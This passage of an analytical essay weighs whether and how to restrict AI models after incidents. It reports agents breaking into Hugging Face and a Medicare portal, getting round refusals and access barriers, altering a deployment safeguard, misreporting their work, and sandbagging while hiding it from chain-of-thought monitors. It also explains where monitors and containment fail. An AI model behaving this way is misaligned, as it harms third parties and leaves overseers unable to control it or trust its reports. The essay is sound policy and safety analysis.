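ignoring the chance that the retraining introduced a new fault. Ten clean results on tests that would each expose the disposition one time in five bring the figure down to about 3 per cent. But if the developer used those same ten tests in the retraining, the model may pass them whether or not the disposition has gone, and the figure stays near 21 per cent.

One objection is that incidents usually have several causes. Anthropic believes that sealing its tests off from the internet would have prevented all of its break-ins. Read literally, the criterion would make Mythos 5 a different system as soon as someone cut its internet connection, even though its habit of treating real people as part of a simulation would remain. The criterion therefore has to cover every cause that could operate in the proposed use. A laboratory that keeps the model offline might be able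 to ignore the habit, but a customer who gives it internet access could not.

Whether a cause lies within the system also depends on where the system ends. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that safety engineers first draw a boundary, with the parts the designer controls inside it and the environment outside. If the boundary is too small, nobody deals with some of the risks the designer is responsible for, and if it is too large, the designer has to answer for risks they can't control. The open connection in Anthropic's tests was bad luck in the environment if the boundary is drawn tightly around Claude, but a defect that Anthropic and its partner could have found if it is drawn around the whole test.

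A more practical objection is that the cause is often unknown. OpenAI had only a best guess about why GPT-4o became so flattering. A developer making such a guess holds most of the evidence and wants to sell the product, so it matters who has to prove what. If two models share a base or training method, it is fair to presume that the cause remains unless the developer provides evidence that it doesn't. Without that presumption, a developer could defeat any restriction by saying that nobody knows what went wrong.

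### Six hard cases

The table applies all the criteria to six common changes. "Either" means that the change could go both ways.

| Change | Weights | Base | Training method | Safeguards and permissions | Name | Is the cause still present? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical weights with new safeguards | Same | Same | Same | Different | Usually the same | Yes, if the fault is in the weights, though the safeguards may prevent harm |
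| Further training on the same base | Different | Same | Partly the same | Either | Either | Presumably, until new kinds of test suggest otherwise |
| A successor trained with the same method | Different | Usually different | Same | Either | Usually different | Yes, if the method produced the fault |
| A smaller model trained on the old one's outputs | Different | Usually different | Different | Either | Usually different | Possibly, if those outputs contain the fault |
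| An unchanged model with wider permissions | Same | Same | Same | Different | Same | Yes, and the model can now do more harm |
| A new model under the old name | Different | Either | Either | Either | Same | Only if the new model shares whatever produced the fault |

New safeguards lower a system's risk and wider permissions raise it, though neither changes the model's weights. According to Long, engineers' arguments for a system's safety apply only under stated operating conditions. A safety case for a model that drafts emails therefore no longer applies once someone lets the model send them.

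Distillation means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. The smaller model receives none of the larger one's weights, but if some of the outputs show the larger model overstepping a limit and getting a good result, the smaller one may learn to do the same. The developer can remove the examples it recognises as bad, but inaccurate reports are harder to catch because a false report of finished work looks much like a true one.

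GPT-6 Astra is a real example of a successor model, though OpenAI had changed its method as well as its model. On a test based on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a rate of 48 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol without its public safeguards and 0 per cent for Astra. That is a large improvement in the behaviour that caused the trouble, though OpenAI cautions in Astra's system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability. But according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain in simulations. OpenAI's training may have removed one form of the behaviour and left a more general willingness to overstep limits, or Astra may simply be more capable and complete attacks that Sol would have failed at. In either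 case, the 0 per cent result alone doesn't show that the cause has gone.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The decision followed the company's own tests, not a public incident. Eight days earlier, an OpenAI agent in training had reached an outside chatbot when it was supposed to be offline, but OpenAI said this was a different model.

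In the tests, GPT-6.1 Astra had sometimes carried on with a project without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between the model's greater persistence, an improvement on the "laziness" of slackening when a task gets hard, and the risk of unauthorised action.

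This trade-off suggests a possible shared cause. OpenAI had also trained its July prototype for persistence, and its long-horizon model kept looking for ways round restrictions. If rewarding persistence tends to make models overstep, all three could have the same fault for the same reason, regardless of their weights and names. OpenAI could test this conjecture by varying only the reward.

Outside experts mostly approved of OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative called it great news, but he wanted independent oversight so that such choices would not depend on a company's voluntary process. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield considered it a small step and asked for enforceable rules led by governments. Andrea Baronchelli of City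 St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone debated the matter, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He acknowledged that the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

Baronchelli's comparison makes a persuasive case for holding the model back but is less helpful in deciding what to do next. A carmaker can remove faulty brakes and show them to an inspector, but a developer has no separate part to remove and can only retrain the model and look for changes in behaviour. Barez warned that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem does not necessarily fix the underlying issue, and he asked for evidence that an improvement holds beyond those tests. Baronchelli added that the behaviour of interacting agents can depend on the size of the group, so tests of a single agent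 may not predict what many will do together. Running more copies of an unchanged model can therefore change the system too.

OpenAI reportedly kept the shelved model's base for further training. On 17 November, seven weeks after the announcement, it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) presents this model as the next version after a pause to establish stronger safeguards. If GPT-6.2 Astra comes from that base, banning the name "GPT-6.1 Astra" would not have blocked its release, but banning the base would have.

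The causal criterion gives a less clear answer. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the main alignment findings from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). On most alignment tests, particularly those involving long tasks with tools, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. However, it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This resembles one of the faults for which OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was that it gave users inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Because these comparisons use GPT-6 Astra as the baseline, they do not show how much the new model improved on the shelved one.

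OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra gave more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Both findings make the similar scores less reassuring. On this evidence, it would be fair to presume that part of the reporting fault remains, and to judge the release by whether the stronger safeguards can contain it.

### What "substantial modification" means in EU law

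Under the EU's AI Act, a conformity assessment checks that a high-risk system, such as one that sorts job applicants, meets the Act's requirements. The provider will have to repeat this assessment after a "substantial modification", which Article 3 defines as a change, made after the system has gone on the market or into service, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. If another company makes such a modification, it will take over the provider's duties.

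This settles some of the hard cases. Renaming a system doesn't modify it, so a new name gives the provider no fresh start. Changing a system's purpose can count as a modification even if nobody retrains the model, which covers some cases of wider permissions. A repair that affects a high-risk system's compliance triggers a new assessment, so the provider can't simply announce a fix and keep relying on the old assessment.

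The EU AI Act's definition of "substantial modification" compares a change with the provider's original plan, not with the cause of any incident, so it does not show whether a fault has survived. Retraining that the provider planned from the start may not count even if it brings a fault back, while an unplanned repair may count even if it works. The concept is also part of the rules for high-risk systems, which do not cover a general-purpose model merely because it is powerful.

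For general-purpose models, the European Commission's view is closer to the shared-base criterion. Its July 2025 guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as part of a single model's life cycle, so a retrained model still counts as the same model. The rule is meant to determine which documentation duties continue, and it does not show that the retrained model behaves like its predecessor.

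### How an outsider could check the version

All of this assumes that someone knows which version is running, and customers usually don't. The weights stay on the developer's computers, and customers exchange text with the model over the internet. Comparing answers from one day to the next proves little, because a model's answers vary by chance and a developer can change the instructions or filters around a model without changing its weights.

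Audrey Tang, who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, points out in *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!* (2026) that "Model 4.5" today and "Model 4.5" tomorrow might be different models. Even if an inspector uses open tools, no outsider can confirm that the inspector examined the system now on sale, or that the published record of the test is complete. Tang contrasts this with commercial operating systems, where each component now normally has a hash, a short string of characters computed from a file. Even a tiny change to the file produces a different hash, so two copies with the same list of hashes have the same contents.

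Tang proposes three steps. First, the developer would publish a hash for every deployed version as part of the model's name, and run the model in a mode where the same input always gives the same output, so that others can repeat a result. Second, the developer would run the tests behind a system card inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that can certify which program ran in it. It would also keep complete transcripts that nobody could alter. Third, the developer would place an exact copy of the deployed system in escrow and commit in advance to the conditions for revealing it, for example once public models match it on every risk the developer tracks. Anyone could then check the old hash and transcripts.

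Escrow makes outsiders wait, perhaps for years. Tang suggests using zero-knowledge proofs in the meantime. This mathematical technique would let a developer prove that a particular model produced a particular output without revealing the weights.

These measures would work very well for the narrowest question about sameness, which is whether two files are identical. If a regulator had restricted one version and the developer put the same file back on sale under another name, the matching hash would reveal it. A different hash would prove much less, because any retraining changes the hash, even if it leaves the fault in place. To apply the causal criterion, an outsider would also need a certified record of which base model the system came from, what training followed, and which version produced each set of test results. The instructions, tools and filters would need hashes too, since a change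 in any of them can make a safe system dangerous.

### Two opposite errors

If a restriction applies only to a model's name or exact weights, a developer can escape it by renaming the model or training it for another day. A rule should not depend on the developer's good intentions, though nothing suggests that OpenAI chose the name GPT-6.2 Astra to evade a restriction, and GPT-6.1 Astra was under none that a new name could evade. Distillation, including by a rival, can also pass a fault from a restricted model to a copy, which a restriction on the original developer would not cover. OpenAI evidently takes unauthorised copying seriously, since thezvi quotes it as saying that it had strengthened its protections against it.

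If a restriction applies to every model with the same base model or training method and can never be lifted, it will eventually block a model that no longer has the fault. Users then lose a useful product. The developer also has less reason to repair a faulty model, because the repaired version would face the same ban, and may prefer to start again with a new base that nobody has studied as closely.

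How to balance the two errors depends on their costs. Let r be the probability that the cause is still present, H the net harm of releasing a model that still has it, and B the benefit lost by withholding a model that doesn't. Restriction does less expected damage than release when r × H is greater than (1 − r) × B, or equivalently when

r > B / (B + H).

If the harm is nine times the benefit, the threshold for release is a 10 per cent probability that the model is still unsafe. In the invented example, that probability is still 53 per cent if the developer only renames the model. It is 21 per cent for the retrained model, which should stay restricted. After ten clean results on tests that played no part in the retraining, it falls to about 3 per cent, and the developer may release the model.

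## More capable models and confidence in controlling them

A model that no longer has the fault behind an incident may still be too dangerous to release, because it may fail in some other way and do more damage than its predecessor could. The third premise of the argument for restriction is that the remaining risk is too great given the benefit and the control available. GPT-6 Astra is a good test of this premise. Astra had no part in the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI considers it better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part. But Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed at the Critical level of cyber capability. OpenAI says that a model at this level, given the right tools, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

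Control over a model can come from its own disposition, from an environment where it cannot do harm, or from overseers who notice and stop harmful actions. A developer who is wrong about these only believes it has control, as OpenAI did with its test environment in July.

### What the model tends to do

In one test, OpenAI had models use realistic office software, such as email, web browsers and sales tools. The instructions were ambiguous and the permissions complicated, but every task had a safe solution. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the rate of misaligned outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases or data leaks, was 18.8 per cent for Sol and 3.4 per cent for Astra.

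Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* quotes these two figures, but both were measured without the confirmation policy that OpenAI includes by default in the product customers receive. This policy tells the model when to stop and ask the user for approval. With it, the rates were 8.0 per cent for Sol and 3.0 per cent for Astra, so Astra was still better, but by much less.

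Two further tests are stronger evidence of a changed disposition, because OpenAI built them after Astra had finished training. In one, a second model had just refused permission for an action. Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5 per cent of runs and Astra never did. In the other, the model met a barrier such as an access warning. Sol tried to get round it 64 per cent of the time, and Astra 19 per cent. The stakes were mostly low and the usual safeguards were off, but 19 per cent is still substantial.

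AISI tested Astra in simulated cyber exercises where earlier attempts had failed and an internet connection seemed to have been left open by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. Astra therefore usually obeys stated limits but is less reliable at working out unstated ones. It often suspected that the exercise was simulated, and AISI could not tell how much this affected its behaviour.

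Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Apollo had only three days for its tests, and at the highest reasoning setting about half of Astra's samples included a remark that the model was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way. Apollo's caution is a better guide than OpenAI's description of Astra as its most aligned model, which reassures customers but doesn't show how the model will behave in situations nobody has tested.

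### What its surroundings allow

A model with no way to reach a bank account can't empty it, whatever its disposition. Closed networks and narrow permissions therefore provide a kind of control that doesn't depend on understanding the model. But how well they work depends on the model's capabilities.

OpenAI gave both models 22 challenges built around software similar to components of its own internal systems. Nearly all of this software had flaws that nobody had reported before. Sol broke into one and Astra into ten. OpenAI says further layers of security surround these components. Irregular, Anthropic's testing partner, found a similar jump on a different set of challenges, from 34 of 226 solved to 86, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

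An environment that contained Sol may therefore fail to contain Astra, even if nobody has changed it. There is good evidence that an environment can contain a model if another model at least as capable has tried hard to break out and failed, and a direct check has shown that the connections are closed. A long record without escapes by weaker models may be reassuring, but it isn't good evidence that the environment will contain a stronger one.

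Permissions also fail if the model can alter them. OpenAI reran 54,218 of its staff's past coding tasks in simulation to see how Astra would have handled them. In one, Astra changed a safeguard that had stopped it from putting unreviewed software into live use. In another, it set up a recurring assistant with far wider permissions than the job required. The confirmation policy has a related weakness because it depends on the model choosing to ask. A payment system that blocks payments until the user approves them would be a firmer limit.

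OpenAI tightened its internal security after July. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that in mid-August many research workloads involving Astra were still on hold until they could meet a stricter security standard. OpenAI's acceptance of the delays suggests that it took the problem seriously, but only tests can show that the new isolation works.

### What overseers can notice and stop

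OpenAI's monitors read a model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. Astra's chain of thought is less useful for monitoring because Astra is better able to control what it writes there. When OpenAI told models to follow a rule about how they wrote their reasoning, Astra complied in 60.9 per cent of cases of medium length, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol. When Astra was asked a history question and told to think about something else, it described a sunlit desk and a ceramic mug in its chain of thought, then answered correctly.

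Astra also relies less on written reasoning. AISI estimates that, without writing any reasoning, Astra can solve mathematics problems that take a person 31 minutes about half the time. The equivalent figure for Sol was under four minutes. A monitor therefore cannot read some of Astra's thinking, because Astra does not write it down.

The most worrying result came when OpenAI told the models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor reading the chain of thought caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11 per cent of Astra's. A developer who can't detect such errors can't be sure that a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities means the model lacks them.

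Monitors did much better when they could also see the model's actions. OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy system, and a monitor with the full record caught every successful attack. Astra also seems unable to hide long, complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. OpenAI can therefore expect to notice a conspicuous attack more reliably than subtle sabotage of research.

Detecting an unsafe action is useful only if someone can stop it in time. OpenAI's monitor for customers runs alongside the agent instead of approving each step, and OpenAI acknowledges that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes. For some requests through OpenAI's developer interface, the monitor can raise an alert but can't connect the separate steps or pause the work. In sabotage tests on a copy of OpenAI's internal systems, Astra sometimes avoided triggering the highest alert level, which pages the security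 team. To test a monitor, a developer can plant known failures and measure how many it catches and how quickly it stops them. This is more informative than a period without alerts.

### How Astra can be better behaved and harder to monitor

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of Astra's release, reports both findings. It explains that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to evade its monitors. In OpenAI's alignment tests, where the model received no such instruction, Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol.

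The two findings are compatible because one concerns how often a model misbehaves and the other how likely overseers are to notice when it does. Suppose monitoring catches 95 per cent of Sol's misaligned outcomes (an invented figure). At Sol's default rate of 8.0 per cent, 0.4 per cent of tasks would contain an unnoticed failure. Astra's default rate is 3.0 per cent, so its monitors would have to catch at least 87 per cent to match that. If they caught only 80 per cent, Astra would have more unnoticed failures than Sol, even though it misbehaves less often.

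OpenAI's explanation has two weaknesses. One is that Astra did not always need to be told to evade monitors. In the decoy test, when OpenAI only mentioned that a monitor was reading Astra's reasoning, Astra wrote much less of it, and that monitor caught a substantially smaller share of the attacks. OpenAI had told Astra to attack, so this does not show that Astra would attack on its own, but it does show some tendency to reveal less when watched.

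The other is that some of the evidence for good behaviour comes from monitors. In the simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor relied on the models' reasoning to flag 34 severe actions by Astra and 73 by Sol. If Astra's reasoning reveals less, the monitor may have missed more of its severe actions. If it missed half of Astra's and none of Sol's, the true counts would be 68 and 73, and most of the improvement would disappear. Nobody knows whether this happened. The office-software test should be less vulnerable to this problem, because an unauthorised purchase is visible whatever the model wrote beforehand.

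Some of OpenAI's researchers see the trend as serious. Several of them, including the chief scientist Jakob Pachocki, had co-written a 2025 paper calling this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at the company, said he was "deeply worried" by the decline, according to Transformer, a publication about AI policy. OpenAI has promised not to accept further decline beyond some limit unless it has new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. The system card doesn't give the limit, so outsiders can't yet tell when OpenAI would have to act on the promise.

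### Expected harm when the stakes rise

A lower failure rate doesn't guarantee less harm. Over N uses, each with probability p of a failure that does average harm h,

expected harm = N × p × h.

In the office-software test without the confirmation policy, p fell from 18.8 per cent for Sol to 3.4 per cent for Astra, a factor of about 5.5. If N or h then rises tenfold, expected harm nearly doubles (10 / 5.5 ≈ 1.8), even though the model fails far less often.

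The tenfold rise is an illustration, not an estimate. The calculation also assumes that the test ratio holds in real use, that customers give both models similar tasks, and that overseers stop the same share of each model's failures. The result depends heavily on which of OpenAI's measurements is used for p.

| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Rate divided by | Expected harm after a tenfold rise in N or h |
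|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office software, no confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% | 5.5 | 1.8 times |
| Office software, default settings | 8.0% | 3.0% | 2.7 | 3.8 times |
| Unauthorised transactions, default settings | 7.4% | 4.3% | 1.7 | 5.8 times |
| Severe actions flagged in simulated coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% | 2.1 | 4.7 times |

A rise in N and a rise in h have the same effect on total harm, but they affect the third premise differently because it compares p × h with b, the benefit of one use. If ten times as many people use Astra and nothing else changes, total harm rises 1.8 times on the first row's figures while total benefit rises tenfold, so each use brings the same benefit with less expected harm. If instead each failure does ten times the damage, p × h rises 1.8 times, and the premise comes closer to being true unless the benefit of each use also rises. Total harm still matters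 when it falls on people who get none of the benefit, as it did at Hugging Face.

For most failures, a tenfold rise in h is implausible. An unwanted purchase does about the same harm whichever model makes it. Astra's extra capability matters mainly in rare cases, such as an attack on a well-defended system that Sol could not have carried out. If one failure in 10,000 does 100,000 times as much harm as an ordinary one, it contributes about ten times as much expected harm as the other 9,999 combined. A test with a few hundred failures would probably not include such a case. The fall from 18.8 to 3.4 per cent reflects ordinary failures, so it doesn't show whether Astra's rare ones are acceptable.

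### Limited access to Astra's cyber capabilities

OpenAI responded by releasing Astra widely and restricting the capability most likely to produce those rare failures. Ordinary customers get a version whose filters block most advanced cyber work, and accounts that OpenAI considers risky get stricter limits. A small group of testers got access to advanced cyber capabilities first. Wider access was to follow through Daybreak Blue, a programme for organisations and individuals whose identity and purpose OpenAI has checked.

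Showing that a flaw can be exploited helps defenders decide what to repair first, but it also helps attackers. Astra completed 2.4 per cent of tasks of this kind with ordinary access and 92 per cent with Daybreak Blue. For authorised mock attacks, the completion rate rose from 7.4 to 76.9 per cent. In a separate test of advanced cyber work, Astra fully completed only 3.5 per cent of requests even with Daybreak Blue, and OpenAI still wants to block many of those requests.

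A higher tier, Daybreak Red, offers models trained specifically for security research. It launched with GPT-5.6-Cyber, which completed 95 per cent of researchers' requests, compared with 1.5 per cent for the ordinary Sol, according to OpenAI figures reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. On 5 November OpenAI added GPT-6 Cyber, which Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, describes as an Astra model.

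OpenAI identifies two dangers, malicious users and a model that takes unauthorised action by itself, as happened in July. Vetting customers deals well with the first, but vetted access could make the second worse, since even an honest security company receives a model with looser filters. Monitoring continues under vetted access. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company also trained the new model to stay within the scope researchers set. For users with looser filters, the evidence for that training matters more than the vetting.

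### What restriction costs

The third premise also depends on the benefit a restriction would take away. Withholding a new model may leave people with a worse one. Had OpenAI held Astra back, many customers would have kept using Sol, which produced more than twice as many misaligned outcomes as Astra at default settings. This is a good argument against withdrawing Astra altogether, but a weaker one against limiting its cyber work, because customers would still get the improvement in their other work.

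Narrow limits have drawbacks too. OpenAI warned that its checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks and tasks unrelated to security. Developers should measure these interruptions and adjust the limits as evidence accumulates. An interruption usually wastes some of the user's time, which is far less harm than a successful attack on a critical system could do to other people.

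Security workers have a more specific complaint, that providers' filters block defensive work, and the July break-in supports it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. This required submitting large amounts of real attack code, which the providers' filters blocked because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. The attacking agents were running without such filters.

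Fortune (2026) credited the Chinese model with detecting the attack as well, but the trade publication SC Media reports that Hugging Face's AI-based alert system detected it, and that AI agents then helped to analyse more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. The filters therefore hindered the investigation but not the detection of the attack. That is still a serious problem when a company is trying to learn which passwords an intruder has taken.

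Vetted access is the best reply. With Daybreak Blue, Astra completed every task in OpenAI's test of finding, analysing and patching flaws, and TechRadar lists incident response among the programme's uses. Cost need not exclude smaller defenders either, because in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, OpenAI commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for those who protect essential services.

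SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, considers this kind of arrangement inadequate and advises defenders to test a capable open-weight model before they need one, because "an exception process is not a fallback". Advance approval would remove the delay, but a victim using a hosted model would still have to send attack data, and perhaps stolen credentials, to another company. Hugging Face cited keeping that material in-house as a second advantage of GLM-5.2.

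This shows that defenders need some capable model under their own control, but not that they need one a developer has restricted, since Hugging Face completed its analysis without a restricted model. The case for access to the most capable models would be stronger if an open-weight model had failed at the task, and it may become stronger as attacks grow more sophisticated.

The remaining objection is that restricted users will go to less careful suppliers. Mozilla estimates, according to Tom's Hardware, that open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed American ones. They are often cheaper, and others can modify them to remove their refusals. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, adds that it is almost impossible to trace or destroy every copy of a released open-weight model. Restricting a hosted model might therefore push some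 users towards open-weight models, which nobody can restrict after release.

Whether this defeats the purpose depends on how many users move and how much worse the alternative is. Let s be the share of risky use that moves, and k the expected harm of each use on the new system divided by that on the old one. Restriction reduces total harm only if s × k is less than 1. If 30 per cent of risky use moves to a system three times as harmful, the product is 0.9 and restriction helps slightly. If half moves, the product is 1.5 and restriction increases harm. A broad ban is more likely to fail this test than a narrow limit, because a narrow limit gives most customers no reason to leave. A few months' lead can also be useful if defenders use it to repair flaws before equally capable models become available to everyone.

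A rule that covered every supplier would reduce the incentive to move. Perrigo reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a ban on open-weight models but wants government testing before release for every model above a certain capability, open or closed. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that he believes many of the industry's safety concerns are sincere, but warned against letting the companies form a "safety cartel". Developers of closed models gain when governments restrict their cheaper rivals, or when fear of those rivals persuades governments not to restrict closed models. Their estimates of s and k, like their estimates of p, therefore need independent checking.

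## Whether lost trust is a reason of its own

Most of what outsiders know about Astra's failure rates comes from OpenAI, which also sells the model. According to the fourth premise of the argument for restriction, a developer's assurance that it has fixed a fault is not enough. People who accept this premise often cite lost trust, and some think lost trust justifies a restriction whether or not the fault has been fixed. Whether they are right depends on what trust is and how the developer lost it.

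### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier imagines a local shop where someone has poisoned some of the food. People with nowhere else to go still buy food there. They may count on the new security guards, or on the shopkeeper's wish to protect his profits, but they now rely on the shop without trusting it. Baier first defines trust as dependence on another person's good will. The truster gives someone the power to do harm and expects them not to use it. Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock, depended on those habits rather than on his good will, so they would have been disappointed but not let down if he had slept in one day.

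Other philosophers doubt that trust requires good will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes "risk-assessment views", on which trusting someone means judging that relying on them carries little risk, whatever their motives. Critics object that this leaves no difference between trusting a person and relying on an alarm clock. The entry also suggests that beyond some point, the more a person monitors and constrains someone, the less they trust them. If so, an inspector who checks every release makes trust in the developer less necessary but does not show trust in it. People may therefore be able to depend on a developer again long before they trust it.

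Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), named three grounds for trusting someone. Ability is skill at the task. Benevolence is wanting to do the truster good, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is keeping to principles that the truster accepts. A developer that has an excellent security team but hides its failures has ability without integrity, while an honest developer may be unable to contain its own models.

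Integrity is easier to judge when the principles are in writing. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires major AI companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and prohibits misleading statements about compliance. Fortune (2026) reports that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI disputes the group's reading of the framework. Even an unresolved dispute like this is more useful than general suspicion, because outsiders can read the framework and decide who is right.

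The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *A Point of View*, thinks that after a scandal we should ask how to make trustworthiness easier to judge, rather than how to restore trust, because trusting someone who doesn't deserve it is a mistake. For her, judging trustworthiness means judging competence, honesty and reliability in a particular matter. She would trust some people to look after young children but not to post an important letter. Similarly, a customer could trust OpenAI to repair a software flaw without trusting it to report the next incident promptly.

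### Whether an AI system can be trusted

Baier's account suggests that people can rely on an AI system but not trust it. Nobody has shown that a model has good will towards its users. A user who feels betrayed by a model may be making the same mistake as someone who feels betrayed by a clock.

The best argument on the other side also comes from Baier. She writes that trusting someone with something usually means giving them some discretion over it and expecting them to recognise the limits of that discretion. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, however good his intentions. Someone who leaves an agent to do a long task gives it similar discretion. OpenAI's long-horizon model exceeded its discretion when it posted results on GitHub against its instructions.

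The babysitter example shows that "untrustworthy" can describe how an agent behaves, but it doesn't show that the agent owed anyone good will. The argument about restriction depends little on whether people call their attitude to a model trust or reliance. Evidence about the model's behaviour belongs under the first three premises either way. The fourth premise is about the people who run the company, and they can certainly betray someone.

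### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

In late May 2026, about six weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, an OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet without permission and one using an improvised message board. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the board to move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop.

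OpenAI has conceded that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. But staff could have seen at the time that the containment had failed. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI knew in late May that models were exploiting a flaw to reach the open internet. Nobody could have predicted an attack on Hugging Face specifically, but an agent that gets online from a supposedly closed test has already defeated the main safeguard. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, dated January 2026, had told managers to escalate safety concerns promptly.

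This case mainly damages belief in OpenAI's ability, because its staff twice noticed unwanted actions without stopping them. It would also damage belief in the company's benevolence if staff had let the test run to save money or meet a deadline, but no published evidence shows that. Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) questioned OpenAI's benevolence over a different matter in September, writing that the company appeared to be putting its models' performance and profit ahead of public safety through changes that would make later investigations harder.

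### The Medicare portal

On 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It read parts of the portal's program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records.

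Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents released in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing past agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. OpenAI took 54 days to find the break-in and another 29 to report it.

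The government was slow too. Services Australia didn't see the email for almost 36 hours, took the portal offline on 15 September, and at first rated the incident "low impact". The prime minister's office learned of it on 19 September. When Anthony Albanese made the breach public, he criticised OpenAI's delay but said the investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the intrusion, according to the Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

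The choice of inbox may have an innocent explanation. OpenAI has a policy for reporting flaws it finds in other organisations' software, and security email addresses are among its preferred channels. That policy suits a researcher who has found a flaw but not exploited it. When a company's own agent has exploited the flaw, the company should make sure that somebody responsible knows.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company had learnt "it is better to inform, even with partial information". That suggests OpenAI had waited to understand the incident fully before disclosing it.

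OpenAI took 54 days to notice what its agents had done, which damages trust in its ability to monitor them. It took another 29 days to tell Services Australia, which damages trust in its benevolence, because anyone else could have used the same flaw while the agency knew nothing about it. How the delay reflects on OpenAI's integrity depends on the reason for it. If OpenAI wanted a complete account first, it showed poor judgement, but if it feared bad publicity, it was putting its reputation ahead of a duty to the agency. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* notes that Baier wrote of trust being "betrayed, or at least let down", a distinction that most later writers ignore. The evidence here shows that OpenAI let the Australian government down, but does not establish betrayal.

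### Lost trust as evidence of risk

The most modest claim about lost trust is that it is evidence of danger. People usually lose trust in a developer for a reason, and that reason may bear on how its systems will behave. If staff at OpenAI saw an alert and let a test continue, outsiders should expect its overseers to stop an agent in time less often than they had thought. They should also expect more harm from any OpenAI system that depends on those overseers, including systems not involved in the incident.

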